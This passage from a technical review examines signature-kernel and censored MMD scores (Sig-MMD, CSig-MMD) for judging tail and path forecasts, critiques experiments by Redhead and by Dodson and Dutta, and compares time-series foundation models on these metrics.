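The energy distance is the squared MMD for the kernel k(x, x′) = |x| + |x′| − |x − x′|. Substituting this kernel into the MMD formula cancels the terms in |x| and |x′| and leaves 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|. Replacing the CRPS with an MMD therefore changes only the measure of similarity. If the new kernel compares whole paths, the score can respond to dependence between hours.

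### Why an MMD is not sensitive to tails by nature

Suppose a forecast takes a fraction e of the true distribution's probability and puts it somewhere else. If P is the truth and R is the distribution of the misplaced part, the forecast is (1 − e)P + eR. Expanding the formula gives

MMD²(P, forecast) = e² MMD²(P, R).

If the kernel always lies between 0 and 1, MMD²(P, R) is at most 2, because neither of its first two terms can exceed 1 and the third cannot be positive. The whole error therefore adds at most 2e² to the squared MMD. Misplacing 1% of the probability adds at most 0.0002, however far the forecast moves it.

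The next table applies this to the operator's usual load distribution, with an RBF kernel of width 4 GW.

| Error in the forecast | Squared MMD, RBF kernel | Increase in expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of probability moved to 70 GW | 0.000157 | 0.0018 GW |
| 1% of probability moved to 1,000 GW | 0.000158 | 0.095 GW |

The two errors are penalized almost equally under the RBF kernel, since both 70 GW and 1,000 GW have almost no similarity to a normal day. Shifting the whole distribution by just 0.11 GW would be penalized as much as either error. The CRPS at least grows with distance, because its kernel has no upper limit. A wider RBF kernel would separate nearby levels better, but it would still have an upper limit.

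### The signature of a path

A kernel for paths needs a way to describe them. The signature describes a path with a list of iterated integrals, which record how far the path moves and in what order. *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (Dodson and Dutta, 2025) compares these integrals to the moments of a distribution.

Take a path with coordinates X¹ and X². The first level of the signature contains the total change in each coordinate. The second contains a number for every ordered pair of coordinates:

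S^{ij} = ∫ (change in Xⁱ so far) dXʲ.

Higher levels repeat the integration, so level k has dᵏ terms for a path with d coordinates.

Let the horizontal coordinate be the load in a northern region and the vertical coordinate the load in a southern one. Each load rises by 1 GW over an evening. If the northern load rises first, the path goes right and then up. The northern load has already risen by 1 GW when the path moves up, so S¹² is 1. The southern load has not yet changed when the path moves right, so S²¹ is 0. If the southern load rises first, the two values swap.

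| Path | Level 1 | S¹¹ | S¹² | S²¹ | S²² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then up | (1, 1) | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Up, then right | (1, 1) | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Diagonally, both at once | (1, 1) | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

All three paths start and end at the same points, so their first levels are the same, but their second levels differ. The Lévy area is half the difference between S¹² and S²¹, and it equals the signed area between the path and the straight line joining its ends. It is ½ for the first path, −½ for the second and 0 for the diagonal.

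The signature does not depend on where a path starts or how fast it moves, and any stretch that the path immediately retraces cancels out. In a single series, if the load rises by 10 GW and falls back, every term above the constant is zero, the same as if the load had never changed. Dodson and Dutta therefore add a starting point at zero and a coordinate for time, which makes one of the second-level terms the area under the load curve. A sudden 10 GW surge adds 10 gigawatt-hours to that area if it lasts one hour and 50 if it lasts five, so the signature now reflects its duration.

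### The signature kernel and the equation behind it

The signature kernel multiplies matching terms of two signatures and adds up the products. The MMD between sets of paths that uses this kernel is called Sig-MMD. For the paths above, the constant term 1 and the first two levels give a kernel value of 4.5 between the right-then-up path and itself, and 3.5 between it and the up-then-right path. With all levels included, the values are 5.20 and 3.56.

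An analyst cannot list infinitely many terms, and even a truncated list grows quickly. With 100 coordinates, the third level alone has a million terms. Salvi, Cass and colleagues (2020), in *The Signature Kernel is the solution of a Goursat PDE*, found a way to compute the full kernel without listing any of them. Let u(s, t) be the kernel between path x up to time s and path y up to time t. Then

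∂²u/∂s∂t = ⟨ẋ(s), ẏ(t)⟩ u(s, t),

where ẋ and ẏ are the velocities of the two paths and ⟨ , ⟩ is the ordinary inner product. At the start of either path, u equals 1.

The equation follows from how a signature grows. Each new movement extends every existing term by one more integration. Multiplying two extended terms gives the product of the old terms times the inner product of the new movements. So u(s, t) equals 1 plus the double integral of u times that inner product, and differentiating once in s and once in t gives the equation.

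A computer solves it on a grid, with the steps of one path along one side and those of the other along the adjacent side. The simplest scheme computes each new corner of a cell from the three corners already known:

new = left + below − diagonal + ½⟨Δx, Δy⟩(left + below).

Here Δx and Δy are the movements of the two paths across the cell. When the right-then-up path is compared with itself, using one cell for each pair of straight segments, the scheme gives 4, while the correct value is 5.20. Halving the steps gives 4.82. Each further halving cuts the error to roughly a quarter but quadruples the number of cells.

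### Cost and numerical instability

The number of cells grows with the product of the two path lengths. If each path has 24 steps, every comparison needs at least 576 cells. For a 50-member ensemble, one kernel score requires 1,225 comparisons between members and another 50 with the outcome. A graphics processor with enough parallel threads can compute all cells on a diagonal of the grid at once, which makes the running time proportional to path length instead of its square.

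The kernel's values can also become enormous. A straight path of length 1 has a kernel value of 2.28 with itself, and one of length 10 has a value of about 44 million. Changing the unit of load from gigawatts to hundreds of megawatts is enough to make that difference. Alden and colleagues explain that multiplying every path by c multiplies level m of the kernel by c^(2m), so the choice of scale determines how much the higher levels count.

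Cass, Piatti and Pei (2025), in *Numerical Schemes for Signature Kernels*, report that the grid scheme loses accuracy and stability on paths that oscillate strongly. They replace its simple update with polynomials. On short simulated paths, their method was about 100 million times as accurate as the grid scheme, even when that scheme used a fine grid.

Dodson and Dutta make the computation more stable by passing each point of a path through an RBF kernel before taking the signature. They also divide the data by the square root of the number of grid points, which worked in their tests but has no theoretical justification. *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (Redhead, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 64-bit arithmetic, rescales every series and replaces the RBF kernel with a Laplace kernel, which falls off with distance instead of squared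 distance.

The RBF step keeps a single path with a very large movement from dominating the score, but it also means that the kernel hardly distinguishes a large excursion from a far larger one, as in the example of 70 and 1,000 GW. Redhead and colleagues accept that plain Sig-MMD does not favour forecasters who get the tail right, and they censor the paths first to correct this.

### Whether signature scores detect missing dependence

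Redhead and colleagues simulated several related series and damaged the forecast by removing dependence over time, removing dependence between the series, or adding sudden jumps. The table shows each score relative to the true distribution's score, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Score | No dependence over time | No dependence between series | Jumps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 2.07 ± 0.05 |
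| Energy score | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.01 | 2.93 ± 0.08 |
| Variogram score | 1.00 ± 0.04 | 1.07 ± 0.05 | 1.00 ± 0.04 |
| MMD, RBF kernel | 1.33 ± 0.33 | 1.33 ± 0.33 | 16.67 ± 0.67 |
| Sig-MMD | 1.06 ± 0.06 | 1.08 ± 0.05 | 1.88 ± 0.13 |

The first three scores did not change when dependence over time was lost, as expected, because they are averages over time steps. An energy score for the whole path would be strictly proper and would respond, though only weakly. Sig-MMD rose, but by no more than its variation between runs. The ordinary MMD rose more but was noisier. The ratios are hard to compare across rows because, for a perfect forecast, the CRPS still includes the uncertainty in the outcome, whereas the MMD is zero apart from sampling error.

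Alden and colleagues examine the same difficulty in statistical tests. With few sample paths, a test based on Sig-MMD often fails to distinguish two processes that differ. Rescaling the paths makes the test more powerful, and in some cases the biased estimate works better than the unbiased one.

Dodson and Dutta got a clearer result with a simulated wildfire. They changed one parameter of the forecast model at a time and compared 50 forecast paths with 100 simulated outcomes. For vegetation growth, the signature score, energy score, variogram score and mean squared error all responded similarly. For fire spread, which links neighbouring places as well as successive times, the signature score rose much more steeply than the others when the forecast made fire spread too fast. It stayed fairly flat when the forecast made fire spread too slowly, because the fires died out and the paths looked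 alike. An analyst worried about under-forecast disasters would want the score to respond more strongly when the forecast fire spreads too slowly than when it spreads too fast.

### Signature scores for weather forecasts

Dodson and Dutta also applied the method to real forecasts from WeatherBench 2, a public collection of weather model output. They used 10% of the forecast start times in 2020, spread evenly over the year, and followed each forecast for 15 days. They compared FuXi, a machine-learning model, with the ensemble mean from the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based system. They also compared NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning, with the full IFS ensemble. The variables were temperature, wind speed near the ground and geopotential, which describes the height of pressure surfaces.

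The signature scores mostly agreed with the conventional ones. NeuralGCM beat the IFS ensemble on nearly every variable and measure. The main disagreement was over FuXi's wind forecasts outside the tropics, which had a larger squared error than the IFS mean at long lead times but a smaller signature distance on long paths. Dodson and Dutta conclude that FuXi's winds behaved more realistically over time even where individual values were less accurate.

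Two features of the design weaken that conclusion. First, the squared error at day 15 covers only that day, while the signature distance for a 15-day path also includes the easier early days. Dodson and Dutta give this reason for another disagreement, over geopotential in the Northern Hemisphere. Second, averaging an ensemble smooths the forecast, which helps reduce squared error but makes the path less like real weather. The comparison may therefore reflect the use of a mean as much as the quality of FuXi.

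The method also lost some of the spatial dependence it was meant to capture. The researchers computed a separate path for each latitude band to weight the bands properly, so the score could not capture dependence between bands. They left out rainfall because its many zeros do not suit the solver.

Finally, they trained a small generative network on the signature score to forecast geopotential. They used data from 2010 to 2018 on a coarse global grid and held out 2018 for testing.

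| Steps in the path | R² | CRPS ÷ standard deviation | Calibration error | Relative quantile error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 1.48 |
| 15 | −0.02 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 1.40 |

R² is the share of variation that the forecasts explain, and calibration error is the median gap between the stated and actual coverage of the forecast intervals. Dodson and Dutta report that the network outperforms climatology for paths of up to 15 steps, partly because its CRPS stays well below one standard deviation. But one standard deviation is too easy a benchmark, because a forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution has an expected CRPS of 0.564 standard deviations if outcomes are normal, and at most 0.577 whatever their distribution. At 15 steps the network's CRPS is 0.586 standard deviations, slightly worse than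 either figure, which is consistent with its negative R².

Only the last column measures the tail. It adds up the relative errors of 50 quantiles between the 90% and 99.99% levels, so a total of 1.5 means that the forecast quantiles were on average 3% too high. The network overestimated extremes at every path length. The experiment did not include an otherwise identical network trained on the CRPS, so it cannot show whether the signature score caused this.

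## Restricting the signature metric to the tail by censoring

Most of the paths that Sig-MMD compares are ordinary, so errors in the body can outweigh errors in the tail. Redhead and colleagues (ICML 2026) address this with CSig-MMD, which moves ordinary paths to a single point before computing the distance, as censored scores do for single values. The metric then ignores errors in the body. However, it needs many extreme paths, and it seems to combine outcomes from different days in a way that can hide a forecaster's lack of information.

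### How CSig-MMD works

Let F be the forecast distribution of paths and G the true one.

1. Give each path x an importance I(x). Depending on the version of the metric, this is how unusual the path is or how much it matters for a decision.
2. Convert the importance into a weight w(x) between 0 and 1. The weight follows an S-shaped curve around a threshold τ, so paths far above the threshold get a weight near 1 and ordinary paths a weight near 0.
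3. Choose a fixed, ordinary path p as the pivot.
4. Keep the share w(x) of each path's probability and move the rest to the pivot. This gives the censored forecast F* = wF + (1 − m_F)δ_p, where m_F is the total probability kept and δ_p puts all its probability on p. Censor G in the same way.
5. Compute the squared MMD between F* and G* with the signature kernel.

The paper describes w as the chance that a path is censored, but its formula uses w as the share kept, and only the formula's version concentrates the metric on the tail.

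Suppose the grid operator has a 50-member ensemble of load paths for tomorrow evening. Two members have a weight of 1, one has a weight of 0.5 and the other 47 have a weight of 0. Censoring keeps 2.5/50, or 5%, of the probability and moves 95% to the pivot. Suppose also that the true distribution would keep 10%, that all extreme paths are alike, with a kernel value of 1, and that each has a kernel value of c with the pivot. The squared distance is then

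(m_F − m_G)² × (2 − 2c).

With c = 0.2, this comes to 0.05² × 1.6 = 0.004. An ensemble could also have the right share of extreme paths, 10%, but the wrong kind, such as one-hour surges instead of three-hour ones. Its squared distance would then be 0.1² times the squared MMD between its extreme paths and the correct ones. The metric therefore depends on both how often extremes occur and what they look like.

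Censoring removes errors in the body but does not magnify errors in the tail. The limit on an MMD with a bounded kernel still applies, so the penalty for missing a 1% tail entirely is at most 0.0002.

The gradual weight also leaves the metric partly sensitive to the body of the distribution. If ordinary paths have a weight of 0.02, a forecast that gets all of them wrong can add as much as 2 × 0.02², or 0.0008, to the metric, which is four times the largest penalty for missing a 1% tail. Only a weight of exactly zero makes the metric ignore a path. Redhead and colleagues choose the steepness of the curve adaptively, and a steeper curve reduces the body's influence.

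They also released a software library that makes the computation practical for large benchmarks. When it processes 64 sequences at once, it is up to 3.58 times as fast as a standard implementation, but its peak memory is almost 4.9 gigabytes, compared with 66 megabytes for the standard one. When it processes one sequence at a time, it is about four times slower than the standard implementation.

### Why the pivot must lie outside the region

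Suppose the operator chose an extreme evening as the pivot, and the true distribution gives that evening a 10% chance and ordinary evenings a 90% chance. Censoring moves the 90% to the pivot, where the other 10% already is. Forecasts that give the extreme evening a 0% or 100% chance also end up with all their probability on the pivot. The three censored distributions are therefore identical, and both bad forecasts get a perfect score. If the pivot were an ordinary evening, the three distributions would keep 10%, 0% and 100% of their probability on the extreme evening, and the metric could distinguish them.

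The pivot should also be unlike the extreme paths, because the penalty in the formula above shrinks to zero as c approaches 1. With a pivot just below the threshold, the score would barely distinguish a missed extreme from an ordinary evening.

### Two definitions of the tail

The February 2026 version of the paper defines the tail by the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean, given how the coordinates usually vary together:

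D² = (s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m).

Here s is the vector of terms in a path's signature up to a chosen level, and m and Σ are the mean and covariance of those terms. For example, suppose the loads in two regions usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. An evening when both rises are two standard deviations above average has a distance of 2.1. If one rise is two standard deviations above average and the other is two below, the distance is 8.9.

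This definition requires much more computation when there are many series. With 18 weather variables and time, the first three levels of the signature contain 7,239 terms, and their covariance matrix has about 26 million distinct entries. Redhead and colleagues left out two common test datasets, on electricity and traffic, for this reason. They suggested using the signature kernel for the censoring as well, which the later version does.

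| | February 2026 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of a path | Mahalanobis distance of its truncated signature | Low average kernel similarity to the training paths, or a utility tied to a decision |
| Threshold | 95% quantile, or 80% for datasets with few extremes | High quantile of the training values, such as 80% or 95% |
| Pivot | The zero path | The mean of the training paths |

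A tail that starts at the 80% or 95% quantile covers much more of the distribution than the 1% extremes that many risk analysts care about.

Neither distance measures how dangerous an evening is, because an evening of oddly low or erratic load may be as far from normal as one with a dangerous peak. The later version also standardizes every path by reversible instance normalization, which subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both computed from the same window of data. If the operator subtracts the evening's own mean, an evening with load 5 GW above normal throughout looks the same as a normal evening, so no threshold can mark it as extreme.

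Defining importance by a decision avoids some of these problems. For an investor with holdings a, the later version uses

U(x) = aᵀμ_x − (γ/2) aᵀΣ_x a,

where μ_x and Σ_x are the average returns and their covariance along the path, and γ measures aversion to risk. Redhead and colleagues call this the Sharpe ratio, but it is a difference, the average return minus a penalty for volatility.

The metric keeps the paths with the highest utility, so the "tail" here consists of exceptional opportunities. Crashes have low utility, so the metric moves them to the pivot. A forecast that gives crashes no probability can therefore get the same score as one that predicts them correctly, provided both describe the best outcomes equally well. An investor worried about losses would have to keep the paths with the lowest utility instead.

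For the portfolio utility, Redhead and colleagues argue that the pivot, which is the mean path, must fall below the threshold because averaging removes extreme returns and volatility. But removing volatility also removes the penalty for it, which raises the utility. If a portfolio has independent returns over 96 steps, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, the mean path has a utility of about zero. When γ is above about 35, more than 95% of actual paths have a negative utility, so the pivot lies inside the region. With a standard deviation of 5%, this happens when γ is above about 7. Analysts should therefore compute the pivot's utility and check that it is below the threshold.

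### The focus experiment

The February version tests the metric on simulated paths from a Gaussian process, a random process whose values are jointly normal. It compares the true distribution with three flawed forecasts:

- one replaces ordinary paths with sine waves but keeps the extreme paths;
- one draws from a heavy-tailed t-distribution with 2.1 degrees of freedom;
- one draws from a uniform distribution between −√3 and √3, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 but no values beyond 1.73 standard deviations.

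Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | MMD, RBF kernel | Sig-MMD | CSig-MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy body, correct tail | 0.702 | 1.756 | 10.41 | 0.155 | 0.158 | 0.000000 |
| Tail too heavy | 0.578 | 1.615 | 5.62 | 0.103 | 0.230 | 0.000203 |
| Uniform, no tail | 0.564 | 1.488 | 3.58 | 0.004 | 0.058 | 0.000153 |

CSig-MMD is the only score that ranks the noisy forecast with the correct tail above the uniform forecast without one. Quantile loss also gives the same ranking as the CRPS.

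The experiment's table lists a CRPS of zero for the true distribution, which cannot be its expected score, because even a perfect forecaster does not know the outcome in advance. If values at each step follow a standard normal distribution, as the limits of the uniform forecast suggest, the true distribution has an expected CRPS of 0.564. By the gap formula, the uniform forecast's expected score is only 0.006 higher. The CRPS therefore hardly penalizes the missing tail, even though 8% of outcomes fall outside the uniform forecast's range. This small difference supports the case against the CRPS better than the published table, which makes the uniform forecast's penalty look like 0.564.

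The noisy forecast scores zero because all its altered paths are ordinary, and censoring moves ordinary paths to the pivot. This confirms that censoring works as designed, but a model that predicts sine waves on most evenings is still a poor one. Redhead and colleagues therefore advise reporting the censored and uncensored scores together. A low CSig-MMD with a high Sig-MMD indicates that the errors are mostly in the body.

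Of the other two forecasts, CSig-MMD ranks the one with no tail above the one whose tail is too heavy, which would worry many users. An operator who pays 100 times as much for a shortage as for spare capacity would usually prefer the heavy tail. Because the metric is a distance, it does not show whether a forecast overstates or understates extremes, so the operator also needs a measure that does, such as the occurrence ratio.

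The experiment also cannot show that the tail alone caused these penalties. If the t-distributed and uniform values are independent from step to step, as their description suggests, those paths are also less smooth than the true ones. The published scores include no measure of variation between runs.

### Whether the metric detects missing dependence

Redhead and colleagues also say that the CRPS can improve when a forecast drops the dependence between time steps. But in their simulation, the forecasts with and without this dependence have the same distribution at every step, so their expected CRPS is equal and any difference in their observed scores is due to chance.

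The evidence that signature metrics do better weakened between the two versions. In the February version, removing dependence over time raised Sig-MMD more than twelvefold, from 0.0007 to 0.0092, and CSig-MMD from 0.000051 to 0.000078. In the later version, Sig-MMD rose by only 6%, and the change in each metric was about one standard deviation.

The February version also measures statistical power at a 5% false-alarm rate. Power is the share of trials in which a test detects a flawed forecast. The errors come from a benchmark by Marcotte and colleagues. The table shows the power for the smallest and largest settings.

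| Error in the forecast | Sig-MMD, 8 dimensions, 64 samples | CSig-MMD, 8 dimensions, 64 samples | Sig-MMD, 64 dimensions, 512 samples | CSig-MMD, 64 dimensions, 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mean | 100% | 98% | 100% | 48% |
| Wrong scale (exponential) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Missing skewness | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Missing correlation | 70% | 8% | 98% | 0% |

CSig-MMD almost never detects the missing correlation. Redhead and colleagues explain that no sample fell in the tail region, so the metric defaulted to zero. But about 26 of the 512 true paths should lie beyond a 95% threshold, so the threshold cannot have been the 95% quantile of the true paths in this test.

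They recommend a lower threshold for stable data with thin tails. Their exchange-rate results show that CSig-MMD approaches Sig-MMD as the threshold falls and more paths count as extreme. Lowering the threshold therefore increases power but reduces the focus on the tail. Analysts should set the threshold in advance, from training data.

### Tests on decisions and storms

The later version applies the metric to two decisions, choosing a portfolio and providing cloud-computing capacity. The portfolio test uses the utility described above, and the capacity test gives most weight to paths with high system-wide load. Redhead and colleagues report a clear ranking of foundation models for capturing the overall distribution, but no clear winner for predicting system load. They conclude that models capturing the overall distribution well do not produce forecasts with high practical utility.

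This conclusion goes too far. The lack of a clear winner may only mean that the models perform similarly or that there is too little data, and Redhead and colleagues give standard deviations only for their smaller experiments because of the computation required. Also, a score restricted to high-utility paths measures how well a forecast describes those paths. To find out how much a forecast is worth, an analyst has to use it to choose the portfolio or the capacity and then compare the actual returns or costs.

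If a provider books capacity separately for each hour at fixed prices, the simpler pinball loss at the right quantile level is enough, because it measures the excess cost. CSig-MMD is more useful when the cost depends on the whole path, for example when reserves last two hours but not three.

The storm-event test gives mixed results, and quantile loss does better than CSig-MMD in part of it. Each class of storm contains only 3 to 17 events, too few to settle which score is more useful. In a class of three, one of two equally good methods would win every event a quarter of the time. In a class of 17, a method would have to win at least 13 before chance became an unlikely explanation, and testing several classes makes a lucky result more likely.

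### Pooling outcomes from different forecasts

In a simulation, the analyst can compare a forecast with as many true paths as needed. With real data, each forecast has only one outcome, so the analyst must either score each forecast against its own outcome or pool forecasts and outcomes from many forecast periods (windows) and compare the two collections. Redhead and colleagues mention batches without ground-truth samples. Since every window has an outcome, this suggests that they pool the outcomes in a batch and that some batches have none in the tail region.

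Pooling checks only whether the average forecast matches the average truth. A forecaster who ignores all current information can pass this check, for the same reason that the climatological forecaster passes a tail calibration check.

Suppose half the operator's evenings are mild, with a 1% chance of an extreme path, and half are hot, with a 19% chance, so the overall chance is 10%. Suppose also that all extreme paths are alike and have a kernel value of zero with the pivot, so the squared distance is 2(m_F − m_G)². The table compares three forecasters by their expected error with unlimited data.

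| Forecaster | Chance given on mild evenings | Chance given on hot evenings | Squared distance, pooled | Average squared distance, evening by evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1% | 19% | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the weather | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.016 |
| Confuses mild and hot | 19% | 1% | 0 | 0.065 |

The pooled metric gives all three forecasters a perfect score, including the one who expects trouble on the wrong evenings. This criticism applies only to real data, because the simulations draw every path from one fixed distribution.

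Batches without extreme outcomes cause another problem. If windows are independent, a batch of 16 has a 44% chance of containing no path beyond the 95% quantile, and a batch of 64 has a 4% chance. If the threshold is sharp, a forecast with no tail has a distance of exactly zero on such a batch, while a forecast with the correct tail is penalized for any extreme paths it contains. Leaving these batches out would be no better, because it would select cases by their outcome and so favour forecasters who exaggerate.

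The choice of estimate also matters in small samples. Under the same simplified assumptions, the biased estimate of the squared MMD gives a forecast with no tail a better average score than the true distribution when there are fewer than (1 − m)/m samples on each side, where m is the probability of the tail. This threshold is 19 samples for a 5% tail and 99 for a 1% tail. The unbiased estimate avoids this error on average, but it still varies widely when few paths are extreme.

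Scoring each forecast against its own outcome with the kernel score would solve the pooling problem. Dodson and Dutta define their uncensored signature score this way, and the pysiglib library provides a function for it. To concentrate the score on the tail, an analyst would censor the forecast and outcome in each window before scoring them, then average over windows. If an evening is ordinary, censoring replaces the outcome with the pivot, and the score penalizes a forecast with many extreme paths for the false alarm. The average then distinguishes the three forecasters in the table, although the operator still needs enough extreme evenings to tell differences between their scores from noise.

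## Simple and complex machine-learning forecasters compared in the tail

A complex forecasting model has many parameters but few extreme cases to learn from, so a simpler model might do better at the extremes even if it does worse on average. Redhead and colleagues reported such a result in February 2026, when two linear models won more often on the censored path metric CSig-MMD than on the CRPS. The evidence is weak, since in their later comparison of foundation models the ranking changed mainly because the metric compares whole paths, and much less because it concentrates on the tail. Coverage at the 1% and 99% quantiles gives a different ranking again and depends heavily on how each model represents its forecast distribution.

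### Linear models against neural networks

The February comparison tested eight forecasters on nine datasets. They included a seasonal naive forecast and these four trained models:

- DLinear separates a moving-average trend from the rest of the series, forecasts each part with a linear map from past to future values, and adds the two.
- NLinear subtracts the latest value, applies one linear map, and adds the value back.
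- PatchTST cuts the series into short patches and feeds them to a transformer, the type of network behind large language models.
- N-HiTS combines fully connected networks that read the series at different time resolutions.

The trained models had quantile heads, which are output layers that give several quantiles for each time step instead of a single value.

The two linear models together had the best CRPS on three datasets and the best CSig-MMD on five. N-HiTS was best on three datasets by CRPS and one by CSig-MMD, and the seasonal naive forecast was not best on any dataset by either score.

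Redhead and colleagues did not test whether chance could explain the differences in these counts. If all eight forecasters were equally good, a given pair would win at least five of nine datasets between them about 5% of the time. The rise from three wins to five is weaker evidence, because it may reflect a different winner on only two datasets. If each change were equally likely to go either way, both would favour the linear models a quarter of the time.

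The linear models also had the best energy scores on five datasets. The energy score gives no extra weight to the tail, so their advantage may come from how they handle several series at once. On ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, they had the worst CSig-MMD of all the trained models.

The tail in this comparison was also broad, with about a fifth of paths counting as extreme on three of the datasets. A model that describes these unusually shaped paths well may still misestimate the 99% quantile of tomorrow's load.

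Redhead and colleagues suggest that the complex models overfit, or that their output heads limited their performance, but they tested neither explanation. If overfitting is the cause, the complex models' disadvantage should shrink as the training data include a larger number of extreme cases. Comparing different output heads on the same network would test the second explanation.

The later version of the paper covers six foundation models. It does not include DLinear, NLinear, PatchTST or N-HiTS in its main results or appendices, so only the February experiment supports the result for linear models.

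Results for the body of the distribution, from the 10% to the 90% level, favour complex models. Adler and colleagues compared five foundation models with ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network trained separately for each dataset. On five of the six datasets, the foundation models' forecast frequencies were generally within about 5 percentage points of the observed frequencies. ARIMA and N-BEATS were less well calibrated, with intervals that were too wide. The foundation models were better calibrated even on data simulated from a simple linear process that ARIMA can represent exactly. But the comparison did not cover the tail, where overly wide intervals may do less harm because the usual danger is too many exceedances.

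### Foundation models under the path metrics

The later version compares the six foundation models on 12 datasets at four forecast lengths each, for a total of 48 comparisons. One of the models, Sundial, generates whole paths by flow matching, which gradually transforms random noise into samples. A model wins a comparison if its score is significantly lower than the runner-up's. Otherwise the leading models tie. In this table, the extreme paths for CSig-MMD are those least similar to the training paths.

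| Model | Sig-MMD wins | Sig-MMD ties | CSig-MMD wins | CSig-MMD ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundial | 21 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| Chronos-2 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Chronos | 9 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Moirai | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Moirai-MoE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TimesFM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Average scores for each dataset show that the ranking changes mostly because of the switch from the CRPS to Sig-MMD, which changes the best model on eight of the 12 datasets. Restricting Sig-MMD to the tail then changes the best model on only two, electricity and traffic. On the four datasets used to test a higher threshold, raising it from the 80% to the 95% quantile does not change the order of the six models.

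Censoring may matter so little because the weighting is gradual, with a curve about as wide as one standard deviation of the importance values. If those values were normally distributed and the threshold were their 95% quantile, a typical path would still have a weight of 16%, and paths below the threshold would make up about 85% of the total weight. On the illness dataset, the leading models' censored distances are about 90% of their uncensored ones.

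Redhead and colleagues attribute Sundial's lead to flow matching, which they argue preserves dependence over time in the tails. But Sundial is the only flow-matching model in the comparison, and its training data also differs from that of the other models. Its margins are often small. On the cloud-computing data, for example, it scored 0.1742 against 0.1750 for Chronos-2. The significance tests compare five runs with different random seeds on the same test data, so they cannot show whether the lead would hold on other data. The 48 comparisons also overlap, since each dataset appears four times and four of the datasets cover just two electricity transformers, each at two time resolutions.

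Some of the published scores are doubtful too:

- TimesFM's CRPS is twice its quantile loss on all 12 datasets, apart from rounding. A forecast with no spread has exactly this property, because its CRPS is the absolute error and its average quantile loss over symmetric levels is half of that. The researchers probably scored TimesFM on a single path, although it can issue quantiles.
- Moirai-MoE has no published scores for electricity and traffic, but the tally counts those eight comparisons as losses.
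- Chronos-2's CRPS is about three times its quantile loss, while the ratio for the other models is close to two. It has the best quantile loss on 11 datasets but the best CRPS on only one, so the two scores probably rest on different quantile levels or different samples.

The last problem does not affect the comparison between path metrics and step-by-step scores. Switching to Sig-MMD from the quantile loss, rather than from the CRPS, also changes the best model on eight of the 12 datasets.

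### How the ranking depends on the definition of the tail

Moirai beat Chronos-2 on extreme weather data in the February version, but the order is reversed on both such datasets in the later version. There, Chronos-2 has a CSig-MMD of 0.018 against Moirai's 0.031 on ERA5, and 0.025 against 0.063 on EWELD, which records electricity use during extreme weather. The two versions define extreme paths differently and use different pivots, so it is unclear which change reversed the order. The February scores may also contain an error, because Moirai's quantile loss on EWELD was 91, while its CRPS of 0.34 implies an average quantile loss of about 0.17.

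The exchange-rate dataset gives a cleaner comparison because the later version scores the same forecasts (lower is better) under two definitions of the tail. The general definition keeps paths unlike those in the training data, and the portfolio definition keeps paths on which an investor would do well.

| Model | CRPS | Sig-MMD | CSig-MMD, general | CSig-MMD, portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | 0.0212 | 0.0588 | 0.0136 | 0.0069 |
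| Chronos-2 | 0.0288 | 0.0539 | 0.0122 | 0.0191 |
| Moirai | 0.0191 | 0.0837 | 0.0458 | 0.0108 |
| Moirai-MoE | 0.0194 | 0.1649 | 0.1275 | 0.0318 |
| Sundial | 0.0229 | 0.0661 | 0.0146 | 0.0498 |
| TimesFM | 0.0653 | 0.1749 | 0.0791 | 0.0347 |

Sundial is third under the general definition and last under the portfolio one. Moirai rises from fourth to second. Chronos leads under the portfolio definition, but Redhead and colleagues note that its training data included exchange rates, which may have given it an advantage.

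They also checked which scores pick the most useful model when simulated decision-makers act on the forecasts. Each task used one dataset, with five random seeds and four settings for risk or cost, so its 20 trials are far from independent.

| Score | Best model identified, portfolio | Best model identified, cloud capacity |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Quantile loss | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
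| Sig-MMD | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| CSig-MMD, general | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| CSig-MMD, matched to the task | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The portfolio result supports matching the scored region to the decision, because the general censored metric, on which Sundial leads overall, never identified the best model for the investor. For cloud capacity, however, the much simpler quantile loss identified the best model just as well and ranked all the models more accurately than either censored metric.

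A definition of the tail can also give a good score to a model that predicts no extremes. One version of CSig-MMD keeps paths with high total load. On one of the transformer datasets, it gives Chronos, Chronos-2, Sundial and TimesFM a score of zero to four decimal places, while Moirai scores 0.013 and Moirai-MoE 0.034. Redhead and colleagues think many test batches in that dataset contained no extreme outcomes. If so, even TimesFM, whose forecasts apparently had no spread, could get a perfect score by predicting none.

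### Coverage at the 1% and 99% quantiles

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026) tests four models at extreme quantiles on 42 dataset configurations. It compares each quantile's stated level with the share of outcomes at or below that quantile. The table gives the average absolute difference in percentage points.

| Quantile level | Moirai-Base | Chronos-2 | Chronos-T5-Small | Sundial |
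|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 13.3 | 15.4 |
| 5% | 3.1 | 3.3 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 5.8 | 14.3 | 20.2 |
| 90% | 4.2 | 4.6 | 10.4 | 19.3 |
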